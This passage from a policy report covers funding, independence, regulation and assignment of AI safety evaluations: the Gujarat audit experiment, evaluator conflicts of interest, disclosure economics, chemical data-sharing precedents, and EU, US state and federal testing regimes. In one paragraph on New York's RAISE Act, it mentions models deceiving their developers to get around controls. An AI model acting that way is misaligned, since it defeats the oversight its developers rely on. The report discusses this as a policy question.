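| Philanthropy | $13.6 million in revenue for METR in 2025 | Its donors | Often |
| Prizes and bounties | Set by the sponsor | The sponsor's definition of success | Only if the rules require it |

### The Gujarat audit experiment

Evidence from another industry suggests that changing who pays can make evaluators more honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly audit. They used to choose and pay their own auditors, who knew they could lose the next contract if they wrote a strict report. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, run with the state regulator at 473 plants.

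Half the plants stayed with the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of measuring pollution.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings agreed with the engineers'.

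Under the old system, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, though a proper one at a textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors apparently weren't taking all the measurements. They reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements found 59% of plants above it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit.

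The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly when the pool was paying them, so it is unlikely that the new system had simply attracted better auditors. False reporting continued, however. Under the new rules, 39% of reported smoke readings still fell just below the legal limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

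Pollution fell as well, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement came mainly from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator usually saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

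Duflo and colleagues introduced all the reforms at once, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the central pool would have achieved without the others. They doubt higher pay would have worked without the repeat measurements, since auditors could have pocketed the money or passed some of it back to the plants. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests the bonuses helped. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the researchers didn't assign the bonuses at random.

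The experiment applies only partly to AI. Pollution readings follow a standard procedure, and another team could repeat them, typically about ten days later. Evaluators can repeat automated tests in a similar way. If running a biology test costs $500,000 for each of five models, repeating a random fifth of the work adds $500,000 to a bill of $2.5 million. But a laboratory trial that takes eight weeks is expensive to repeat, and two expert teams may disagree in good faith about a threat model.

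Random assignment would also be harder than in Gujarat, which had dozens of audit firms. Perhaps only a few organisations can properly test a frontier model for dangerous virology capabilities. An embedded evaluator also needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where learning about a client is costly.

Gujarat's plants also had no right to refuse an audit, and a regulator could punish them for the findings. A developer that lets outsiders in voluntarily can respond to honest reporting by ending their access. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators falsify results on a scale close to that of Gujarat's auditors, so a pool may have fewer false reports to prevent. Still, the same auditors reported differently depending on where their pay came from, at least when somebody checked their work, and that finding does carry over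 to AI evaluation.

### The dispute over independence

On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter on what independence should require. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

- Developers should rely on evaluators that they don't own or govern and with which they have no other significant business. Pay must not depend on the findings.
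- They should bring in several evaluators with different expertise, and let them report disagreements.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms, with only narrow and time-limited redactions.
- Companies must not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators need funding that will survive them.
- Evaluators should have access comparable to that of highly privileged employees.

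These rules would let a developer pay its evaluator a flat fee, provided that it kept paying after a bad report. But Accenture appears to fail the first condition, since it is a large customer of the company it will evaluate. The ban on pay that depends on findings would also rule out a bounty for embedded evaluators. An exception for bonuses like Gujarat's might be useful, because they rewarded accuracy whether the reading was clean or dirty.

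Many of the letter's signatories work for evaluators and would benefit if developers had to hire independent ones. Their conditions would exclude some competitors, including consulting firms that do other work for the developer being evaluated. This is a reason to listen to critics who don't work in the field, though it doesn't make the conditions wrong.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes the AI Evaluator Forum's longer standard, AEF-1. One question in the standard is whether anyone on the evaluation team works for the developer at the same time, so someone who left the company last month or is discussing a job there can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman points out that one evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed was in talks with the company about a job. METR disclosed the talks, but readers would not have learned about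 them from the checklist answer. The journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 doesn't stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would still allow Goodfire to evaluate OpenAI. There is no public sign that Anthropic has any say over Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their guidelines, which lets a member with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

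Donors can have similar financial interests. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Suppose a foundation gives an evaluator $10 million and owns $500 million of shares in developer A. If a damaging report lowers A's share price by 2%, the foundation loses as much as it gave. An evaluator that knows about the shares and hopes for another grant may soften its report without being asked. Disclosure would let readers take this into account, and having more donors would make the evaluator less dependent on each one. According to the Impala profile, no single source provides half of METR's revenue.

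Personal ties have also drawn criticism. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to a safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that the appointment came after the investigation ended and that METR takes no money from the companies. Developers and safety officials say that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at AI companies are well suited to testing their models.

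The last reply has some merit. If evaluators could never hire former employees of developers, they would lose many of the people best able to spot a weak test. But the same argument could be used to excuse almost any tie, and waiting periods or the heart specialists' voting rule could limit conflicts of interest without excluding anyone permanently. METR has tightened its own rules, which once allowed donations within limits from individual employees of AI companies, and now says it can't accept any from employees of frontier AI companies. It still uses a significant amount of free computing from developers, which it would otherwise have to buy or do without.

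So far, critics have shown that these ties exist, but not that they changed a finding. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning, which is some evidence of independence. Milder influence would be harder to detect, because if an evaluator avoids an awkward question, readers have nothing to compare.

Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to answer with a new source of funds, because even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer may want access again. Gujarat's plants couldn't use access as leverage, since they had to admit whichever auditor the researchers assigned. A pooled fund could keep paying an evaluator that a developer had denied access, but the evaluator couldn't test that developer's unreleased models.

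## Can rules make developers share tests, results and costs?

A law could give evaluators access to unreleased models, which a pooled fund can't buy. It could also require developers to test their models, disclose what they find, or share methods and data with competitors. These duties solve different problems, though debates about regulation often treat them as one.

A duty to test addresses underspending on tests and a developer's temptation not to look for a danger it would then have to fix. A duty to disclose addresses secrecy. A duty to share methods addresses duplication, as when five developers each design nearly the same biology evaluation. A law that imposes only one of these duties can make another problem worse.

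### How compulsory disclosure can reduce testing

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, studied firms that don't know how risky their products are until they pay to find out. Buyers can't tell whether a silent firm never investigated or is hiding a bad result. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm that investigates can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. A firm gains less from investigating if it must disclose the result either way.

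Suppose there are eight developers, two at each of the four safety grades from the earlier example, which are worth between $10 million and $40 million to customers. No developer knows its grade before testing. At each grade, one developer can test its model for $2 million, while the other has less expertise and would have to spend $10 million.

When disclosure is voluntary, a silent developer receives $21.7 million, because customers think it may not have tested. A developer that tests publishes a grade of 3 or 4 and hides a grade of 1 or 2, so it receives $28.3 million on average. Testing is therefore worth about $6.7 million to a developer. Only four of the eight developers, those with cheap tests, run them.

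Now suppose the law requires developers to publish any result they have. If a developer publishes nothing, customers know it hasn't tested, so they pay it the average, $25 million. A developer that tests is equally likely to be paid $10 million, $20 million, $30 million or $40 million, which also averages $25 million. Testing doesn't raise a developer's expected revenue, so none will spend even $2 million on a test.

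| Rule | Developers that test | Results published | Total spent on testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4 | 2 | $8 million |
| Developers must publish any result | None | None | Nothing |
| Developers must test but needn't publish | 8 | 6, and silence gives away the other 2 | $48 million |
| Developers must test and publish | 8 | 8 | $48 million |

A duty to test works surprisingly well by itself, because customers know that any developer that publishes nothing still has a result, so the unravelling described earlier can begin. But the unravelling would stop early if publishing also gave competitors valuable information, so a duty to disclose would still be useful. Requiring every developer to test is also expensive. Half of them pay $10 million for testing that another developer can do for $2 million, which is a reason to let them share methods.

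The effect is less extreme in Polinsky and Shavell's own model. A firm that knows its product's risk can set a better price, so a test keeps some value even if the firm must publish the result. In one of their examples, half the firms can test at a cost of 0.2 units. A test is worth 0.218 to them under voluntary disclosure and 0.175 under compulsory disclosure, so the compulsory rule ends all testing and lowers social welfare from 0.163 to 0.15. In another example, with safer products, a test is worth 0.22 even under the compulsory rule. The same firms test under both rules, and compulsory disclosure raises welfare from 0.70 to 0.79. Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition for telling which case applies.

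Their case for voluntary disclosure is weaker for dangerous capabilities because they count only harm to buyers, and most victims of an epidemic would never have bought the AI model. The extra testing under voluntary disclosure also makes more good results public, but the bad results, which matter most for a catastrophic risk, stay hidden. But a developer that discovers a danger in private can still fix it, as Amazon did after its radiological result. Their theoretical model omits this benefit because it assumes firms can't make a product safer after learning its risk.

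Compulsory disclosure is unlikely to stop large developers from testing altogether. They have commercial reasons to know what their models can do, and nobody would believe a leading company that claimed it had never tested its models. Disclosure is most likely to discourage extra work whose absence outsiders wouldn't notice, such as another month of elicitation or a laboratory trial with human volunteers.

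### What an inspector would have to verify

Polinsky and Shavell argue that a duty to disclose would do no harm if the government could perfectly control how much firms test, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. They note that US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and don't cover the durability of the cables. Mattress makers must test for resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not for toxic smoke. A law that required "a biology evaluation" could have the same weakness, since a developer might comply by running an old set of multiple-choice questions.

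An inspector would therefore have to verify that A ran the test on the version it was releasing, seriously tried to elicit the capability, and reported every run. Enforcing a duty to disclose is harder, because the inspector must also find out whether A has results it never mentioned. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor can't discover this but that the state at least sometimes can, because it can issue subpoenas and make people testify under oath. An evaluator without such powers would struggle to learn about a test that A abandoned halfway because the early results looked bad.

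Liability could have some of the same effects. If a firm must pay for all the harm its product causes, whether or not it was careless, buyers no longer need to worry about the risk. In Polinsky and Shavell's main model, compulsory and voluntary disclosure then lead to the same outcome, and firms still gain from learning about risks. If firms pay only when they were careless, the original problem remains. Full liability would be hard to achieve for AI, since a large epidemic could cost more than any developer owns, and investigators might never prove which model helped the attacker.

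### How European chemical firms share test costs

Chemical regulators have long made competitors share test data. Under the EU's REACH regulation (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), firms must submit safety data on the substances they make or import in quantity. Firms that register the same substance share studies and split the cost. The rule is strictest for tests on vertebrate animals, which firms may not repeat.

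The European Commission's 2016 rules require "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory" cost-sharing, and a firm pays only for information that it has to submit itself. Suppose five firms have split the cost of a $2 million study, paying $400,000 each. If a sixth firm joins and the costs are split equally, it pays about $333,000 and each of the others gets about $67,000 back.

Firms can disagree about costs, the choice of studies and the terms for newcomers. AgroPages' *EU clarifies REACH data-sharing principles* (2016) reports that the rules gave newcomers the right to ask for a breakdown of the price, and made the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) responsible for ensuring that each substance has a single joint registration. Agreements must also list each item of data and its cost, according to Steptoe's *EU Commission Publishes REACH Data Sharing Regulation*. Obelis, a regulatory consultancy,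 explains that a firm that disagrees with the choice of data can still opt out of sharing those items, but Steptoe notes that it must justify doing so. ECHA's *Guidance on data sharing* has a section on disputes and on how firms can challenge the agency's decisions.

The opt-out would also be useful for AI. If developer B thinks developer A's biology evaluation rests on a poor threat model, requiring B to use that evaluation would save money but could spread A's mistake.

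### How US pesticide firms pay for each other's data

A company that wants to register a pesticide in the United States must give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) research on its effects on health and the environment. When a competitor applies to register a similar product, the EPA can rely on the first company's data if the competitor has offered to pay for them. The competitor cites studies that the agency already has, so the first company doesn't have to hand over a copy.

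The U.S. Supreme Court recounted this system's history in *Thomas v. Union Carbide* (1985). Congress added data sharing to the law in 1972 to speed up registration, increase competition and avoid duplicating research costs. The EPA had to set the payments but lacked the expertise. Disputes over compensation and trade secrets led to a "logjam of litigation" that practically stopped registration.

In 1978 Congress adopted a compromise that the large manufacturers had worked out with firms that wanted to use their data. A company that submits new data now gets ten years of "exclusive-use" rights, during which competitors need its permission to use the data (EPA, *Pesticide Registration Manual Chapter 10*, 2021). The statute (available on govinfo) then lets competitors use the data without permission until the fifteenth year, provided they offer to pay. If they can't agree on a price with the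 owner, an arbitrator sets it, and a court can review the decision only for fraud or similar misconduct. A newcomer that breaks the rules loses its registration, and a data owner that breaks them loses its right to payment.

The compromise didn't end the disputes. *Data Use and Compensation Under FIFRA* (Safir and Reagan, 1984) describes how companies repeatedly argued that letting competitors use their data was an unconstitutional taking of property. In *Mobay Chemical Corp. v. Costle* (1981), a federal judge called one manufacturer's complaints understandable but refused to block the system. The Supreme Court upheld the arbitration rules in 1985. Companies were still fighting over compensation when *Syngenta Crop Protection, Inc. v. Drexel Chemical Company* (2009) reached a federal court in the middle of an arbitration.

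The central dispute was over what the data were worth. According to an article in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, companies that produced the data wanted a share of the newcomer's commercial gains as well as of the testing costs. For example, half the cost of a $2 million study is $1 million, but if the study lets the newcomer earn an extra $30 million, a tenth of that gain is $3 million. The producers' argument is reasonable because they also paid for research on products that failed. But a newcomer that isn't in a hurry would rather repeat the study for $2 million than pay $3 million, so testing is duplicated again. Taft's *Think Before You Cite* also warns applicants that they may have to decide without knowing the price.

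It's much less clear how many tests these systems have avoided. The Supreme Court's opinion describes avoiding them as an aim of the 1972 law but doesn't count them. When ten firms share one study, they may avoid fewer than nine others, because some of the firms might have stayed out of the market if they had needed their own. The record shows that competitors can be made to share data if somebody settles the price, but that this can take decades of lawsuits. The Court also pointed out that Congress could have charged newcomers a fee or subsidised the original research directly, which might have prevented some of the lawsuits.

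### What carries over to AI

A chemical has the same toxicity whoever sells it, so one firm's finding applies to another firm's product. AI models differ from one another, so if one developer finds that its model can't guide a novice through growing a virus, a second developer learns little about its own model. The second developer can reuse the first's method, but it still has to run the test. The main exception is a model that anyone can download. If two companies offer the same one to customers, they can share a finding about it, at least until one of them retrains it.

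Payment matters as much for sharing test methods as for sharing pesticide data. Suppose a biology test method costs $2 million to design and is worth $3 million to each of the five developers. If each builds its own, they spend $10 million in total and each gains a net $1 million. If the law makes one developer share its method for free, that developer still gains $1 million but each of the others gains $3 million, so each has a reason to wait for another to build it. If all five split the cost, each, including the builder, pays $400,000 and gains $2.6 million.

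If developers split only the cost of successful methods, the builder still pays for the failures. If only half of A's attempts produce a usable method, A spends $4 million for each success but can split only $2 million of that with others. A fair price would have to cover some of the failed work, and A would have an incentive to exaggerate how much there was.

Test questions, unlike pesticide studies, also lose their value when a competitor reads them. The American practice of citing data in the agency's files suggests a way round this. Developer A could deposit its secret questions with a government institute, which could use them to test developer B's model. B would pay A without seeing the questions, and hazardous material would stay within a small group. To keep the questions secret, the institute would have to run B's model on its own machines, which B might resist.

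Ten years of exclusive use would be far too long for AI, because the models in the laboratory trial were out of date within months and even a good method needs regular revision. A few months might reward A and still leave the method useful to others afterwards.

A duty to share would also achieve little if B couldn't run A's tests. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, want evaluations to be portable, so that different organisations can run them on different computers without much engineering. They suggest software that works with any model and makes evaluations almost "plug and play". Without a portability standard, A could comply by sending B a test so closely tied to A's internal systems that B would find it easier to write a new one.

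A legal duty to share would reduce the antitrust doubts about voluntary sharing but not remove them all. In *Fair, Transparent and Non-Discriminatory Cost Sharing in SIEFs* (2016), the Directors' Contact Group warned chemical firms that unfair cost-sharing could break competition law. Large AI developers could keep a start-up out of the market by overcharging it for a test it was legally required to run.

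### The duty to test in EU law

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a direct duty to test. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that present systemic risk, which covers large-scale harms such as help with weapons or loss of control. Under the Act's original timetable, this duty applied from August 2025 and fines for breaking it from August 2026. Paskov and colleagues list what the European AI Office can do to enforce it:

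- demand information from the developer
- evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so
- require the developer to reduce a risk
- have the model removed from the market

These powers address much of the problem that Polinsky and Shavell identified, because a developer can't lawfully avoid bad results by refusing to test, and an official can check what it did. But Paskov and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that no standards existed for the quality of such evaluations. A developer could therefore meet a duty to evaluate with weak elicitation unless the AI Office objected.

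The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to evaluate their models, report the results to the AI Office and, in many cases, bring in independent evaluators. They agree to publish summaries only where this is needed to deal with the risk. The code notes that sharing evaluation methods can save effort, but it doesn't require developers to share theirs with competitors.

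### Publication and audits in American law

American states have prioritized publication. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with a law in July. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar, apart from Illinois's rules on audits. Their main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

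New York State's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, for example, requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets danger thresholds, assesses models against them and uses third parties. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must also publish summaries of the assessments it carried out under the framework, their results and the extent of third-party involvement.

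The Act doesn't name any test that a developer must run. A developer only has to run the tests it promises in its own framework and publish summaries of the results. If A promises three kinds of test instead of ten, it has less to pay for and less to disclose. A can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Most published frameworks cover only a few kinds of danger, and these rules give developers little reason to add more.

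The penalties may also be too small to change this. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so skipping a promised $2 million test could cost less than running it, at least the first time. Bad publicity might deter developers more. New York's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

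Two provisions in New York's rules make it less risky for developers to look for problems in their models. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The rule exempts deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out, so a developer can test for this behaviour without having to report an incident each time it finds some. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. This gets information to officials without giving it to competitors. However, the duty covers "any assessment", so a developer that makes none may have nothing to send.

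Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could therefore check later whether a developer hid a danger or a trade secret.

Illinois goes further by requiring an annual audit. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent third party to check whether it has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

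The Illinois auditor checks the developer's compliance but doesn't have to retest the model. The auditor could find that A skipped an evaluation it had promised, but A could pass the audit by following a narrow framework. A chooses and hires the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment there. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must be free from financial conflicts, but it may still want A's business the following year.

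US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act in a June 2026 discussion draft (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). Organisations licensed by the federal testing centre, then called CAISI, would carry out audits. Large developers would have to publish a framework and safety reports, and report hazards that the auditors found. The draft would also ban states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the audits could put trade secrets at risk. Public Citizen, a consumer group, doubted that the rules would work without federal staff to enforce them.

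| Law or proposal | Must developers test? | Must they publish? | Must they share with competitors? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if a model presents systemic risk | Mainly a duty to inform the AI Office | No | In force |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for those that sign | Summaries where necessary | No, though it recognises the benefits | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | As their own framework promises | Framework and summaries of results | No | In force |
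| New York RAISE Act | As their own framework promises | Framework and summaries of results | No | Starts January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As their own framework promises, with a yearly audit | Framework, summaries and redacted audit report | No | Starts January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Great American AI Act | Licensed outsiders would audit them | Framework and safety reports | No such duty reported | Discussion draft of June 2026 |

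AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the states' approach, arguing that transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good reason not to write particular test questions into a statute, but a weaker objection to requiring developers to test for a listed danger and letting a regulator update the method. The EU's combination of a law and a code already works roughly this way.

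Developers can learn something from each other's published summaries, but these would rarely include enough detail to repeat a test. New York could ask for more. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), as reproduced by Public.Law, lets the state's new AI office consider further reporting or publication requirements, including "sharing plans and protocols". It is unclear what developers would share or with whom, and the clause appears beside a reference to information about safety incidents, so it may not cover evaluation methods.

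## Which public agency or consortium could assign the work?

Laws can require a developer to test its models, publish results or hire an auditor, but the laws in Europe and the American states don't divide the testing among developers, institutes and third-party evaluators. A public agency or consortium that wanted to do this would need:

- knowledge of which organisation is testing which danger, and on which model
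- access to unreleased models, or the power to get it for others
- money or contracts, so that it can pay for tests nobody has offered to run
- a channel that takes results to someone able to act on them

Suppose an agency wants SecureBio to test developer A's new model for dangerous virology. If the agency doesn't know that A has already hired another team to do this, it may pay for a duplicate test. If it can't get SecureBio access to A's systems, the test has to wait until after release. If it can't pay SecureBio, it has to rely on SecureBio volunteering. And if nobody with authority over the release reads the result, the test achieves very little.

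### The American testing centre

Five developers have agreed to give CAISI access to their models, despite its budget of only $10 million. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed on 5 May 2026 to share unreleased models for tests focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026). By then the centre had reportedly completed dozens of evaluations, some on unreleased models.

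An office that sees five developers' models before release can notice patterns that no single developer can. If all five have good virology tests but weak tests of attacks on industrial machinery, the office could have its own staff test for those attacks. But the agreements are voluntary, and they reportedly let the centre test models, which is different from assigning tests to developers or outside evaluators. Amazon and Meta, which both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, weren't among the five.

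The centre has since become less able to use its position. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November the centre still had no permanent leader, and the head of its parent institute was also its acting director, according to ABC News. A vacancy probably harms an assigning body more than it harms a laboratory. Testers can follow an existing plan while they wait for a new director, but somebody senior has to tell a company or another agency that its preferred test is unnecessary.

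The centre also lacks a public channel for its results. In June the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). If so, the centre did not choose the silence that Congress asked about in August.

Because it reports informally to the White House, officials could also quietly decide not to order a test of a company the president favours. Outsiders would have no way to notice the omission, and unlike when officials soften a finding, there would be no testers who knew the original result. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but a body that assigns tests should publish its list of assignments, even if it has to keep some of the results secret.

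### Washington's unpublished framework

The US government has given the leading role in cyber testing to its national security agencies. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes the classified process that an executive order of 2 June 2026 created for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Security officials build the tests and set a secret threshold. A model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before any release to "trusted partners", which are organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get the most advanced models early.

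*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed the framework by its August deadline. Developers can decline to take part. The tests cover only cyberattacks, so biology and chemistry testing remains with a centre that has no permanent director.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). After a freedom-of-information lawsuit, the administration reached an agreement that month with a non-profit, the Protect Democracy Project. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to hand over key documents anyway.

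Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A developer that knew the threshold could train its model to score just below it, and the tasks might help attackers. But other evaluators need to know roughly what the government tests so they can spend their own money elsewhere. If the classified tests cover power grids but not hospitals, a foundation that didn't know this might pay for another power-grid test instead of a hospital test, and neither side would discover the duplication. Publishing the list of sectors would show attackers what the government isn't examining, so officials might prefer to give it only to vetted evaluators and funders.

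The Federation mainly objects that the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, while federal agencies keep the final decision. The centres don't depend on AI developers for money, because their agreements with their government sponsors restrict outside work, and they already have secure facilities and technical staff. The Federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money.

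This would protect against developers gaining control of whoever tests them. It would protect less against blind spots, because the centres already work for the agencies whose judgement they would be checking.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence doesn't remove the need for an agency or consortium to assign testing. President Trump published it on 29 September with signatures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. These measures affect how well each company supervises itself but do little to stop all six from running the same test. ABC News reported that by November the administration hadn't said how it would monitor compliance.

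### British testers and American permission

UK AISI is better placed than CAISI to assign tests. It has about eight times the budget, gives away its testing software, helps fund METR, and can use classified government information about attackers. It also publishes at least some of its methods and lessons. But it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and most of the developers whose agreement it needs are American.

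In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until after a US review, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), which cites Politico. The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. This is a serious reason, since a model that can find unknown software flaws could be used against those systems if it leaked. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies".

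The administration had reversed its position by 11 October, when the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with the institute before release (carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The dispute was public for less than three weeks, but it shows that a foreign government can interrupt UK AISI's access just by asking. The request might help explain why Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 that September without letting the institute test it first, although the timing alone doesn't establish this.

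Even an orderly queue could leave the second tester too little time. Suppose A finishes a model 40 days before release and American testers use the full 30 days that the executive order allows. If British testers have to wait, they get ten days, which may be enough for their automated tests but not for a full examination, which takes several weeks. If the two governments started together and split the dangers, the Americans could spend their 30 days on cyberattack and the British could spend all 40 on biology. Each would then have to trust the other's work on a matter of national security, which neither may be willing to do.

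### The limits of compulsory testing

A law could require developers to wait for an official test before releasing a model. This would solve the problem of access, but the agency might not have the capacity to test models as fast as developers finish them. If developers finished three models a month and the agency could properly examine only two, 12 models would be waiting after a year, and the next one would have to wait six months for its turn.

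Developers would then press ministers to shorten the tests. If the agency gave in, a model tested for a week by two junior staff could get the same official approval as one tested for two months by specialists. Customers might be reassured either way, and developers might cut back on their own testing because they already had approval. A rushed compulsory test could therefore leave the public worse informed than a thorough voluntary one.

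The agency could shorten the queue by examining only the models that look most dangerous, as UK AISI does when it runs cheap automated tests first. It could also pay other organisations to do some of the work. Either way, someone must decide which tests need government staff.

### Matching each test to a developer

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares four ways to get an evaluation built. The paper is about who should develop a test, and a different organisation may later run it.

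| Who builds the test | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Government institute alone | Secure, independent of companies, can use classified data | Expensive, and does little for outside evaluators |
| Institute with contracted specialists | Adds expertise, still allows classified data | Expensive, and takes coordination |
| Third party with a grant | Flexible, helps the field grow, lets several teams repeat the work | Less public control over quality |
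| AI developer | Expert and cost-effective | Conflict of interest, and less outside oversight |

They propose nine criteria for choosing among these routes. An agency would use them first to identify who could build the test, then to pick the most suitable candidate. The criteria include the expertise the test needs, the sensitivity of the information, the urgency of the danger, the builder's incentives, access to models and cost.

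By these criteria, different parts of A's biology evaluation suit different builders. A threat model that uses classified data on engineered pathogens needs a government institute, perhaps with contracted specialists. But Thurnherr and colleagues warn against exaggerating how much of the work is secret. Much of biological evaluation covers less sensitive abilities, such as whether a model can help someone fix a failed laboratory procedure. A non-profit with virologists on staff could write the questions for those tests with a grant and without security clearances.

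Elicitation is harder to assign to outsiders, because a prompt that gets the most out of one model may not work on another. A's own engineers know the model best, but they have a reason not to test it too hard. The agency could place outside specialists on A's premises or give them remote research access to the model. If A intends to let anyone download the model, the outsiders also need to be able to retrain it, because attackers will be able to. Thurnherr and colleagues think testers should sometimes assume attackers can retrain even a closed model, since somebody might steal or leak it.

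A public body should probably keep the job of setting the danger threshold. Developer A would like a high threshold, and a third-party evaluator that depends on A for work may not want to argue. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend a larger role for publicly accountable bodies when developers and third parties both have incentives that conflict with preventing the harm.

When three organisations divide the work on one evaluation, they must keep good records and talk to each other, because whoever interprets the score needs to know how the others wrote the questions, chose the prompts and set the threshold. This may take too long in an emergency. If a danger could cause harm soon and no adequate test exists, Thurnherr and colleagues would give more weight to speed and let the quickest capable organisation build one.

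Experience in other industries supports a mixed system. Stein and colleagues studied nine auditing regimes and found that governments, or private auditors they appoint, tend to do more of the work where risks are high and information is sensitive. According to Thurnherr and colleagues, the study also found that too much government involvement can make a regime less efficient. Stein co-wrote the Thurnherr proposal, so it isn't an independent endorsement of those findings.

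Grants probably suit a small agency best, because they take the least staff time. Thurnherr and colleagues also propose that governments accredit evaluators, provide public tools and guidelines, and introduce evaluators to developers. These measures could increase the number of organisations capable of testing, but someone would still have to watch for gaps, such as ten grant applications to study virology and none to study industrial sabotage.

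### An international consortium

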